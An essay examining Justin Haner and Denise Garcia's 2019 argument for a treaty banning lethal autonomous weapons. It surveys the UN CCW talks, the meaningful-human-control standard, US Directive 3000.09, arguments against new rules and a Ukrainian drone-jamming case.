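# Justin Haner's case for regulating lethal autonomous weapons

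## What the 2019 article argued and recommended

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Since 2014, governments have discussed under a United Nations treaty whether to ban or restrict such weapons, which opponents call "killer robots". In *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, a seven-page article in the journal *Global Policy*, Haner and Garcia (2019) supported a ban. Justin Haner was then a doctoral candidate in political science at Northeastern University in Boston, where Denise Garcia was a professor. They argued that the technology was advancing without enough public debate or accountability, and they asked the European Union to lead in regulating it.

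Before his academic career, Haner was a US infantry officer and led a rapid-response unit 16 miles south of the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. For his 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Organizing Peace*, he trained software to classify nearly every known treaty signed since 1648, and he concluded that treaty-making has helped to replace war with cooperation. The dissertation won the American Political Science Association's 2024 Kenneth Waltz award for dissertations on security. Brown University then appointed him as a postdoctoral fellow for 2024 to 2026, and the *Justin Haner* page of its Watson Institute describes him as an outspoken advocate of UN reform. Weapons are a small part of his published work. His CV lists two journal articles, the 2019 article and a 2021 study of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Garcia had a longer record on autonomous weapons and sat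 on an international expert panel on regulating them from 2017 to 2022, according to Northeastern Global News' *Military AI* (2023).

The article's abstract states its claims in the authors' own words. The details of the argument come from *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, Laura Díaz's 2021 Spanish summary for Mexico's national university (UNAM), so they are translated paraphrases.

### The weapon, the treaty and the standard

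One of the article's examples is the Super aEgis II, a long-range sentry turret from the South Korean arms maker DoDAAM. By Díaz's account, it can detect, track and attack targets on its own, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have bought it. A soldier decides to switch such a turret on, but if it then runs autonomously, nobody has to decide whether to shoot each person who comes into range.

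The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with 128 states parties in 2026. The treaty works through protocols, legally binding additions that each ban or restrict one kind of weapon, so a ban on autonomous weapons could take the form of a new protocol. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. The group is open to all states parties, and observer states, international organisations and campaign groups may also take part, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. It can only make recommendations to the states parties, which take decisions at annual meetings and at a larger Review Conference every five years. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) gives only a provisional definition of the weapon, covering systems that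 can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

Decisions in the CCW need consensus, which in practice means that no state party objects. Disarmament Insight (2011) pointed out that the treaty's article on the matter does not use the word "consensus", but the practice has held. A single government can therefore block a protocol or strike a phrase from a report.

Most supporters of new rules want a treaty to require "meaningful human control", which means that a person understands an attack well enough, and has enough power over it, to be responsible for it. The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase and derives the standard from two premises (Article 36, 2016). The first is that hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding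 the situation, does not really control anything. On this view, control is meaningful only if the technology is predictable, its user knows the goal, the weapon and the surroundings, someone exercises judgement in time to intervene, and someone is accountable for the result. Control decreases as the weapon operates over a wider area or for longer, because the commander can foresee less. Heather Roff, who helped develop the concept, writes in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that it has always meant rules and processes, never direct human control of every weapon.

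### Six dangers and five competitors

Haner and Garcia begin by observing that spending on autonomous weapons was soaring while five years of UN discussion had achieved little. They then describe six dangers. In the abstract they warn that the technology will probably spread fast and "enhance terrorist tactics, empower authoritarian rulers, undermine democratic peace", and that it is vulnerable to bias and to hacking or malfunction. Díaz reports these dangers at more length than the reasons national laws could not deal with them. Those reasons are mostly easy to supply, though they are stronger for some dangers than for others.

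The best case for international rules is that autonomous weapons will spread rapidly. As computing gets cheaper, more governments, and later armed groups, will be able to build them. Each new owner will make it harder to establish who is responsible for a killing. A national ban would not stop rivals' programmes, and it would do little to reassure a government that fears falling behind. *Global, selective, or both?*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, cites a US commission that used similar reasoning, concluding that the United States could not safely give up autonomous weapons alone while its enemies kept them. The paper argues that only global agreements work against an arms race.

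On terrorism, Haner and Garcia point out that the Houthi rebels in Yemen, Islamic State and Boko Haram had already adapted drones for attacks. Autonomous weapons would add precision and make the attacker harder to catch. Defence would cost more than attack, since a defensive system has to identify its targets safely. None of these groups will sign a treaty, but a treaty could bind their possible suppliers. National export rules are not enough, because a buyer refused in one country can go to another.

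Haner and Garcia worry that authoritarian governments will combine AI surveillance with robot soldiers that never refuse an order. Their main example is China, which was testing social credit systems in about 70 cities and had held more than 30 meetings with other countries interested in tools to monitor and steer public opinion. This danger supports international rules in principle, because national law offers little protection when the ruler who wants the robots also makes the law. But a treaty would need that same ruler's consent, and the available forum, the CCW, deals with armed conflict, so a protocol under it would not cover a police force.

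"Democratic peace" is the observation that democracies very rarely fight each other. One common explanation is that voters bear the burden of war and punish leaders who start one. If machines replace soldiers, voters have less to lose and that restraint weakens. Kayser and Beck (2019), in *Convergence?*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, likewise expect autonomous weapons to lower the threshold for going to war. A parliament could restore some of the restraint, for instance by requiring a vote before every deployment. The need for an international rule is less obvious here than with proliferation, and rests on the idea that each democracy wants assurance that the others have bound themselves too.

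Bias and malfunction mostly endanger people outside the country that approves the weapon. Haner and Garcia cite a prediction that 85% of AI projects will contain errors, caused by the algorithms or by their programmers' prejudices, but this figure covers AI projects in general and is weak evidence about weapons. More specifically, they worry that facial recognition in weapons will produce false matches and that minorities will suffer most from them. They add that attackers can hack such systems and that the systems may behave in ways their programmers did not predict. States have weapons reviews to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it, but at the 2019 talks Austria objected that each state conducts these reviews at its own discretion, so they create no common standard. Kayser and Beck argue that an arms race pushes states to develop weapons as fast as possible, with little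 time to consider the long-term effects, and common rules on testing would at least reduce the incentive to hurry.

Haner and Garcia judged that the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union led the autonomous weapons race in 2019. They compared the five on their efforts to build such weapons, their record with advanced military hardware and their expertise in AI software.

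- The United States came first, with the largest defence budget and the most AI companies, although only a quarter of Americans trusted AI and some firms had refused military work.
- China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and could press its companies to hand over technology, but its pool of talented researchers was a fifth the size of the American or European one.
- Russia planned to make 30% of its combat power partly or fully autonomous by 2030, and did not expect to follow any international norm on such weapons.
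- South Korea led in sentry weapons. Slowing population growth gave its army a reason to automate.
- The European Union could become the dominant power in the field, if its members pooled their expertise through the new European Defence Fund.

The same list shows how hard a treaty would be to get, because most of the governments whose weapons most worried Haner and Garcia could block a protocol and had a motive to do so. In October 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, counted the United States, Russia and South Korea among the opponents of any new international law on the subject. Wareham and Kantack (2020), in *Report on Activities*, reproduce that count and note that China wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production.

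### What they urged and what they reported

Haner and Garcia recommend a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, based on the principle that humans must keep control of the decision to kill. They want a much wider public debate, since taxpayers fund these weapons and 61% of people in an international poll opposed them. They also want the European Union to lead in creating global norms, because the United States, under its "America First" policy at the time, had no intention of acting.

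The article also reports the proposals and positions of others. It says that 28 states had called for a ban, which matches Wareham and Kantack's list for November 2018. Jordan and Namibia brought the number to 30 by October 2019, counting China despite its reservation. The article also cites the European Parliament, which voted 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for a common EU position that would ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons (*Resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, 2018). The resolution also called for an international ban, according to *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018). It did not bind the member states.

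The code of conduct that Haner and Garcia mention was a Franco-German idea, but France and Germany sought much less than Haner and Garcia did. The two countries wanted a political declaration with no legal force, which might later lead to a code of conduct. Kayser and Beck quote the French delegation, which in March 2019 called a binding treaty or preventive ban "premature and counterproductive". Germany described the declaration as a middle ground.

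This is a serious difficulty for the recommendation that Europe should lead. Kayser and Beck, who also wanted European leadership, found that every European state accepted some limit on autonomy in weapons and saw human control as necessary for compliance with the law. Austria was ready to negotiate a treaty at once, but the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom (then still a member of the Union) thought existing law sufficient. Because its members were divided over a ban, a Union that led from its common position in 2019 would have worked towards a declaration instead.

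### Where the UN talks stood in 2019

The expert group met for ten days in 2019, three of them informal. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that by then states agreed that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited, but still disagreed about whether this required new rules. Many wanted a binding treaty, while Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States held that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already covered the problem. The proposals between these positions were the Franco-German declaration, better weapons reviews, and a Portuguese plan for a document setting out how existing law applies.

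The year's main result was a set of eleven guiding principles, which the states parties adopted in November, two months after the article appeared. Ten dated from 2018. They state that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions on using them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that states must check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The eleventh, new in 2019, calls for enough interaction between human and machine to ensure that the weapon is used legally, with the type and amount depending on circumstances.

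The principles cover about half of Haner and Garcia's six dangers. One is that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists will obtain them. Another is that design and testing should include risk assessments, which is relevant to malfunction. None mentions bias, authoritarian rule or the effect on democracies' readiness to fight, and none forbids any weapon. Kayser and Beck judged that the principles do little more than restate existing law, which is hard to dispute based on the text.

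Most states spoke of "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgement". Because the group worked by consensus, the United States was able to have "human control" removed as a stand-alone phrase from the final report, over protests from Brazil and Costa Rica. Russia alone opposed giving the group 30 days of meetings over the next two years, and the states parties settled on ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. After a long dispute over the word "development", they agreed that the group should work on the development of a normative framework as well as its clarification, but this did not commit any state to a treaty.

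Outside the CCW, France and Germany won the support of dozens of foreign ministers for a declaration on autonomous weapons in September 2019. Human Rights Watch called it unambitious in *'Killer Robots'* (2019) and urged the two governments to open treaty negotiations instead. Campaigners were already discussing taking the issue to the UN General Assembly, or to a separate process like the one that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin thought such a process would need a state to champion and fund it, but among the technologically advanced military powers that wanted progress, they found none with a clear interest in starting one.

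## The case for a treaty made by Denise Garcia and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Two years earlier, in December 2017, Garcia had proposed France as a champion in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay for the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. The expert group's first meeting, held a few weeks before, had disappointed her. States could agree only to continue talking the next year, if the CCW could still afford it.

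At that meeting China, Russia and the United States rejected both a treaty and a code of conduct, and said national weapons reviews would show whether each new system was lawful. Garcia replied that some states conduct no reviews and that the review process is not transparent. A government cannot tell whether a rival's review was rigorous, or whether it took place at all, so reviews do little to slow an arms race.

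She also wanted governments to treat the matter as a humanitarian issue, and not only as arms control. The essay mostly asserts this, but Garcia gives her reasons in an earlier article, *Humanitarian security regimes* (2015). She argues there that traditional arms control follows military necessity and economic benefit, and so serves the states that own the weapons. A humanitarian treaty focuses on the people a weapon injures, which gives countries without the weapon a say in the rules. She expects stigma and concern for reputation to restrain even governments that never sign, so the treaty can go ahead without the great powers.

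The 2017 essay ends with three requests. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, should endorse a preventive prohibition on weapons that remove meaningful human control over decisions to kill. Negotiations should move from the CCW to a forum that decides by majority vote. A permanent member of the UN Security Council, such as France, should champion the prohibition together with middle powers in Europe and Latin America.

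The 2015 article gives precedents for all three. The ICRC set aside its traditional neutrality in 1995 to campaign against landmines. Canada then championed the landmine ban, and Norway championed the ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many bomblets. Britain, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, championed the Arms Trade Treaty, which forbids arms transfers that would serve genocide or war crimes. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty in March 2013, Mexico and others took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April with only those three voting against.

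### Why a machine should not decide

Garcia first made her case to a wide audience in "The Case Against Killer Robots", published in *Foreign Affairs* in May 2014. Its opening, reproduced in Afflictor's *Wars Fought By Killer Robots Are No Longer Hypothetical*, describes the spread of drones and cites a US government count of 76 countries with drones in 2012, 16 of which had armed ones. In *Killer Robots: Why the US Should Lead the Ban* (2015), she warned that autonomous weapons would spread the same way to tyrants and armed groups, and that the United States had only a short time to stop it.

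Her legal argument concerns proportionality, the rule that an attack must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military advantage. In *Welcome to the World of Killer Robots* (2019), a restatement of the *Foreign Affairs* article, she asks how a robot would weigh the value of a target against the lives of children in a neighbouring school. The answer depends on circumstances that change during a battle and on values that are hard to quantify. She also wrote that vision systems could not tell a combatant from a child. That claim is much weaker now because image recognition has improved greatly, and she herself expected sensors to get better.

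Garcia thinks a robot capable of complex decisions about whom to kill would be at least as threatening as one that confuses civilians with soldiers. In *Killer Robots: Toward the Loss of Humanity* (2015), she answers supporters of "ethical autonomy", who believe that engineers can program weapons to obey the law more reliably than frightened or vengeful soldiers do. She replies that nobody had demonstrated this, and that even if careful governments managed it, less scrupulous ones would get the weapons too. She adds that full compliance with the law would still not be enough, because moral judgement belongs to people.

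The case for a treaty also rests on accountability. Garcia told Northeastern Global News that laws have developed around human beings, so it is unclear "who will be held responsible" once a robot or software is involved. Suing the manufacturer would rarely help. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic explained in The Conversation (2016) that the United States gives most weapons makers immunity and sets a high standard for proving a product defective, and that foreign victims would usually lack the money and access to sue. If nobody is held responsible for an unlawful killing, the law does less to deter future ones.

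### From killer robots to AI that advises commanders

In her 2023 book, *The AI Military Race*, Garcia asks how governments could cooperate on a problem that none can solve alone. Allison Pytlak, who reviewed it in *Global Policy*'s *Book Review* and once sat on the Campaign's steering committee, lists five conditions:

- authoritative knowledge about the problem
- precautionary rules
- communities of experts
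- campaign networks that cross borders
- cooperation that promotes urgency

The precedents for a treaty include the bans on chemical and nuclear weapons and the agreements on the ozone layer, the oceans and outer space. Pytlak took the main demand in the book to be a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons.

The conditions explain how pressure for a treaty builds, but they explain less well why a government with a useful weapon would give in to it. The ozone agreements worked partly because industry found substitutes for the chemicals, and an army that gives up autonomous weapons may have no substitute for them. In 2015 Garcia's answer was for the United States to act as a champion and put pressure on other governments. She chose France for this role in 2017 and, with Haner, the European Union in 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence Wars* (2021) she again chose the United States, this time to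 lead on AI for the common good.

By then Garcia was worried about military AI in general. She accused a US national security commission of reviving the Cold War thinking that had produced more than 70,000 nuclear weapons. In 2024 she helped shape the Blueprint for Action, a set of voluntary principles that more than 60 countries endorsed at a summit in Seoul. Northeastern Global News' *World leaders want to rein in military AI applications* describes the aim as keeping humans "in the loop" rather than banning the technology outright. Garcia herself does not appear to have abandoned the ban. The contrast is the reporter's, and in the same interview she complained about myths that were delaying a new treaty.

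Garcia's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, a report from the Global Challenges Foundation, is mainly about decision support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. These systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because a person still gives the order, but Garcia argues that they can weaken human judgement. Faster analysis pushes rivals to adopt similar tools, which leaves everyone less time to decide. Commanders may then rely on a recommendation because they cannot wait for a detailed assessment. She considers nuclear weapons the most serious case, since a false alarm from an AI early-warning system could lead a government to authorise a response before it understood what was happening.

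The prohibition she requested in 2017 would not affect most of this. For decision support she recommends transparency, technical safeguards, legal accountability and confidence-building measures between rivals, not a ban. She has also become more cautious about the forum. She writes that the General Assembly could take over the treaty talks and decide by a two-thirds majority, but that this "may fail to get the major military powers' buy-in". She did not raise this concern in 2017, when she asked for a forum that decides by majority. It is a large concession, since the major military powers are the governments most able to build the weapons.

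### How the Campaign's demand changed

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots grew out of *Losing Humanity*, a report that Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published in November 2012. Garcia counted 54 member organisations in the Campaign in April 2015, 64 in 28 countries at the end of 2017, and 93 in 53 countries by April 2019.

The Campaign at first wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Ethik und Militär's *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014) argues that they would be a new method of warfare, "one that should never come into existence". Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) made the same demand. But time for a pre-emptive ban was running out. Garcia's 2017 essay mentions Israel's Iron Dome, whose algorithms decide when to fire at an incoming rocket with no human intervention. Few governments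 would give up such a defence, so a treaty had to distinguish it from weapons that target people to have any chance of wide support.

The Campaign drew this distinction in November 2019, in a text that Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had prepared. It follows what diplomats now call the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) sets out the elements, which apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data:

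- **General obligation.** States must maintain meaningful human control over the use of force.
- **Prohibitions.** States may not develop, produce or use weapons that by their nature lack such control, for example because machine learning makes their effects unpredictable. The same applies to weapons that select people as targets from data such as weight, heat or sound.
- **Positive obligations.** States must keep all other such weapons under meaningful human control, for example by limiting their targets, area and duration of operation.

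The general obligation refers to "the use of force" so that it covers policing as well as war. If an authoritarian state joined, the treaty could therefore cover its robot police, which a CCW protocol could not. Verification is the weakest part of the proposal. Human Rights Watch suggests that states report on their own compliance but leaves the details for later, and an outside observer may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose a drone's target.

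In 2017 the ICRC wanted states to set limits on autonomy but did not ask for a treaty. On 12 May 2021 it recommended new, legally binding rules. It wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting their targets and the duration, area and scale of their use, allowing them only where civilians are absent, and requiring human supervisors who can intervene.

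The ICRC met most of Garcia's first request by endorsing a ban and a treaty, although it would prohibit weapons that are unpredictable or target people, instead of weapons that lack meaningful human control. Its rule on human targets is stricter than hers in one respect, since it would forbid autonomous weapons from attacking soldiers even if a commander understood the weapons well. Weapons aimed at objects such as missiles or tanks would remain legal within limits.

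### What the public thinks

Supporters of a ban cite public opinion as both legal and political evidence. The Martens Clause, part of the law of war since 1899, requires states to consider the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Widespread revulsion at a weapon would therefore count against it even if no treaty mentions that weapon.

The 61% figure that Haner and Garcia cite comes from an online poll in 26 countries, conducted for the Campaign by the research company Ipsos in December 2018. Ipsos told respondents that lethal autonomous weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike existing drones, and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Of the respondents, 61% were opposed, 22% were in favour and 17% were unsure. Opposition was 74% in South Korea, 60% in China, 59% in Russia and 52% in the United States. Two thirds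 of opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill. When Ipsos repeated the poll in 28 countries in late 2020, opposition was 62%. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, an American survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that opponents outnumbered supporters two to one, with military personnel among the most opposed.

These results are consistent, but they measure reactions to the weapons in isolation. In two survey experiments on Americans, published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support for developing autonomous weapons rose significantly when respondents learned that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Respondents also became much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops. Governments give both reasons for building autonomous weapons, so a peacetime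 majority against them might not last through a war.

Horowitz's first result weakens the case for a treaty less than it weakens the case for one country holding back alone. If a treaty also bound rivals, and people believed the rivals were complying, one of the main reasons people change their minds would disappear, but the wish to protect their own soldiers would remain.

### What earlier bans show

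The landmine ban of 1997 is the best evidence that a treaty can change the behaviour of states outside it. Garcia's 2015 article cites ICRC figures showing that 39 countries had stopped making anti-personnel mines, including five that had not joined the treaty, and that the legal trade had almost vanished. She also believes that the treaty dissuaded Israel, another non-member, from mining its barrier with the Palestinian territories. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions covers a weapon that armies valued more. By her account, these munitions made up 80% of US artillery stocks, and the largest producers, the United States, Russia and China, did not join the ban.

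Garcia points out that states banned both weapons despite their recognised military value. But her history of the campaigns weakens the comparison, because campaigners worked hard to show that this value was small. The ICRC published studies, backed by senior commanders, which found that mines took a long time to lay and restricted an army's own movements. Researchers showed that a supposedly reliable cluster bomblet, the M-85, failed more often than expected. Campaigners could also point to victims, especially after Israel fired about four million bomblets into Lebanon in 2006. Garcia conceded in 2015 that the lack of past use would make a campaign against killer robots "substantially harder". And if autonomous weapons prove effective in battle, commanders will be difficult to persuade that they can do without them.

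The stigma has also proved weaker under threat. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had accepted the humanitarian argument against landmines for years, but in 2025 they moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Garcia's reservation about a treaty without the major powers is therefore well founded.

The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for banning a weapon before anyone uses it. CCW states adopted it in 1995, which shows that a forum working by consensus can prohibit a new weapon. The ban did not stop surgeons from using lasers on eyes or armies from using them against equipment, so a ban need not suppress the underlying technology. But Human Rights Watch acknowledges many differences between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the most important are that blinding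 lasers were fairly easy to define and their use was easy to prove, whereas autonomy is a set of features that engineers can add to many weapons and that users can hide.

Haner's research on treaties has little bearing on the case for a weapons treaty. In *Organizing Peace* he counts nearly 80,000 treaties, with the yearly average rising from about 20 in the 17th and 18th centuries to 910 in the 21st. Most early treaties followed a war, while almost all recent ones were signed in peacetime. He credits treaties with the decline of war, but peace may also have led to more treaties, since governments at peace have more opportunity to sign them. The largest groups he describes deal with matters such as trade, transport and borders, where each party usually gains something it wants. Under a weapons ban, a government has to give up an advantage and trust its rivals to do the same, and the number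 of treaties signed cannot show how often governments keep such promises.

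## The case against new binding rules, and the dispute over human control

Opponents of a treaty think it would make governments give up a useful weapon in exchange for promises that nobody can check. The most important opponents, the United States and Russia, hold that the law of armed conflict already limits autonomous weapons.

### Why opponents consider a treaty unnecessary and unworkable

Humanitarian law governs what commanders do, whatever weapon they use. A commander who launches an autonomous drone must, like one who fires a shell, aim at a military target, keep expected civilian harm proportionate and take feasible precautions. If a commander cannot meet these duties with a weapon in a particular place, using it there is already illegal. A treaty would therefore either repeat the law or forbid weapons that can be used lawfully. Russia took this view in the 2019 talks and has since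 maintained that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

Opponents add that weapons have had some autonomy for decades. Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2016 survey experiments, later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he said that about 40 armed forces had deployed such systems since the early 1980s. The Phalanx, a ship's gun, can use an algorithm to shoot down incoming missiles when there are too many for its crew to handle. A radar-seeking missile finds its target after the pilot can no longer control it, even if the radar is on the roof of a school. Horowitz thinks most people accept these weapons because the alternative was the area bombing of the Second World War, and a carelessly worded ban could prohibit them.

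Autonomy may also make attacks more accurate. The United States pointed out in a 2018 paper for the expert group that a robot can hold its fire when a soldier would have to shoot in self-defence. Horowitz sees little ethical objection to a weapon that hits its target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old, provided a person remains accountable. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman concluded in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that if the machines prove more accurate, more civilians will die under a ban.

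A weapon that is more accurate on average is not necessarily safer in every situation. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that machines make different mistakes from people. In tests designed to fool them, image classifiers mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Classifiers have since improved, but an enemy has good reason to look for the remaining errors, many of which a person would notice immediately. The accuracy argument therefore supports giving soldiers a machine's help more strongly than it supports replacing them.

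Verification is a harder problem for supporters of a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can allow a drone that once needed a person's approval to attack without it. A government that complied with the treaty could not be sure that its rivals were doing the same. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), some US defence leaders have said that the country may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

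Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, answered the sceptics in *Stepping Back from the Brink* (2021), an article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*. He concedes that the old method of counting weapons will not work, because autonomy is a function and not an object. He also concedes that autonomy's military value makes it hard to give up while arms control in general is in decline. He would regulate the human role in using force instead of a category of weapon, and he argues that the great powers have a selfish reason to agree. Their advantage will last only until others catch up, and after that, opposing systems that react to each other faster than people can follow might escalate a crisis into a war that neither government wanted.

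This answers the worry about rivals better than an appeal to conscience does, but it does not show how anyone would detect cheating. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy in 2013. Each state would record the sensor data and human commands behind every attack and deposit a digital fingerprint of the record with an international body. After a suspicious attack, investigators could demand the record and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This would expose an altered record, but not autonomous software that a state was saving for a war. Garcia pointed out in 2017 that national weapons reviews, which the opponents propose instead, are no easier to check.

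### The American standard

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They can exercise that judgment before launch, by choosing the weapon, the place and the time, and the directive does not require a person to approve each target.

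American officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than that. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive. But it also covers weapons that need no human intervention once activated, and for these the only person in the loop may be the one who switched them on.

The directive still imposes constraints. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator who wrote to the defence secretary about it in June, lists the main ones: weapons must work as intended, resist enemy manipulation, operate within a limited area and allow people to stop them. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack without targeting people. High-ranking officials can override the policy,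 although a provision drafted in the U.S. Congress requires the defence secretary to report any waiver within 30 days. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about them over several months, the Pentagon would not discuss any particular weapon.

The directive's future is uncertain. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the department 90 days to rewrite the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the department must now also review it every year. The memorandum calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but according to Small Wars Journal (2026) it also keeps commanders personally accountable. One former official told Breaking Defense that 90 days would be enough only for modest changes.

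Some senators wanted to write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law before it could change. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the phrase had never had a clear definition. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make it more specific with a bill that would require human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House version is much less specific, and it was unclear whether Congress would pass the Senate text.

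### What human control requires

Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote the fullest early account of the rival standard in a 2016 briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They call for predictable and reliable technology, an informed user, timely intervention, accountability, and transparency, so that an operator can find out why a weapon acted as it did. Accurate information matters even when people make every decision. In the early days of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility, according to NOTUS.

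Roff and Moyes apply these conditions to each individual attack. The law of war requires the people who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, so a general's order for a whole campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person tells it to. But nobody has settled how large an attack can be or how long it can last, which Roff and Moyes see as a reason for a new rule. Without one, governments could define "attack" so broadly that a single order covered a week of strikes across a province, and still claim to obey the law.

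The United States objects to the word "control". It told the UN that focusing on the word would "obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges", and that no single level of human judgement suits every situation, since computers perform some functions better than people. A pilot may judge an attack well despite having no control over the missile after firing it, and a soldier in full control of a rifle may judge badly. Masoud Zamani, who quotes the American position in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), adds that remote control often fails, as it did for Russia's Uran-9 combat robot in Syria. He would apply the standard of meaningful human control more to the design and review of weapons than to decisions in battle.

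Amoroso and Tamburrini agree that one level of control cannot suit every weapon, but reach a much stricter conclusion. They want a person to be able to prevent a malfunction from killing civilians, to bear criminal responsibility for an unlawful attack, and to make any decision that affects someone's life as a moral agent. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. They distinguish five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

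1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, such as level 4 for defences that shoot only at incoming munitions. Level 3 might be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in deserts or on the high seas, if no civilians are present. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the area and time were so limited that the operator was really choosing the target.

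This addresses the American complaint about a single standard, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules would block a new autonomous weapon until other countries agreed to it, whereas the directive lets a country's own officials approve it. Requiring other countries' agreement would prevent a government from making exceptions for itself, but a country that invented a better missile defence might have to wait for the consent of the rival whose missiles it feared.

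### A drone that loses its radio link

The war in Ukraine has made the choice between these standards urgent. Ukrainian pilots steer explosive drones by video link, which Russian jamming often cuts. Some units use fibre-optic cables instead, but these can break. Horowitz told Schneider that some drones can now fly the last kilometre alone, using software that may contain a library of permitted targets. In a 2025 report for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs one or two drones for a target that used to take five to ten, an advantage few armies at war would give up.

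Suppose an operator sends such a drone against armoured vehicles in a set area, but jamming cuts the link and the drone completes the attack alone. If the operator had already picked out a particular tank and the drone only follows it, all the standards can permit the attack. The disagreement is over attacks in which the drone has to find a vehicle itself.

Existing law would permit the attack if the commander had good reason to expect only military vehicles in the area and the drone could recognise them well enough. The US directive would also permit it after a senior review. The directive's 2012 version did not let a semi-autonomous drone choose new targets if it lost contact, so a drone built to do this counts as an autonomous weapon and is reviewed more closely.

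For Roff and Moyes, the answer depends mainly on the size of the area and the age of the operator's information. The operator can no longer intervene, but Roff and Moyes accept that another system may, such as a timer that aborts the mission. Under their criteria, an attack on one column on one road, a few minutes after the operator last saw it, might be acceptable, but a search of a whole district or a second attack after the first would not be.

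Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally require the jammed drone to abort, because jamming has moved it from level 3 or 4 to level 5 and people are inside the vehicles. Ukraine would then lose much of the benefit of the software. They would also normally forbid the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by its operator, though they call it a borderline case. Britain's air force found that an early version, which worked only in this way, was incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and had the missile modified so that a person could select the target.

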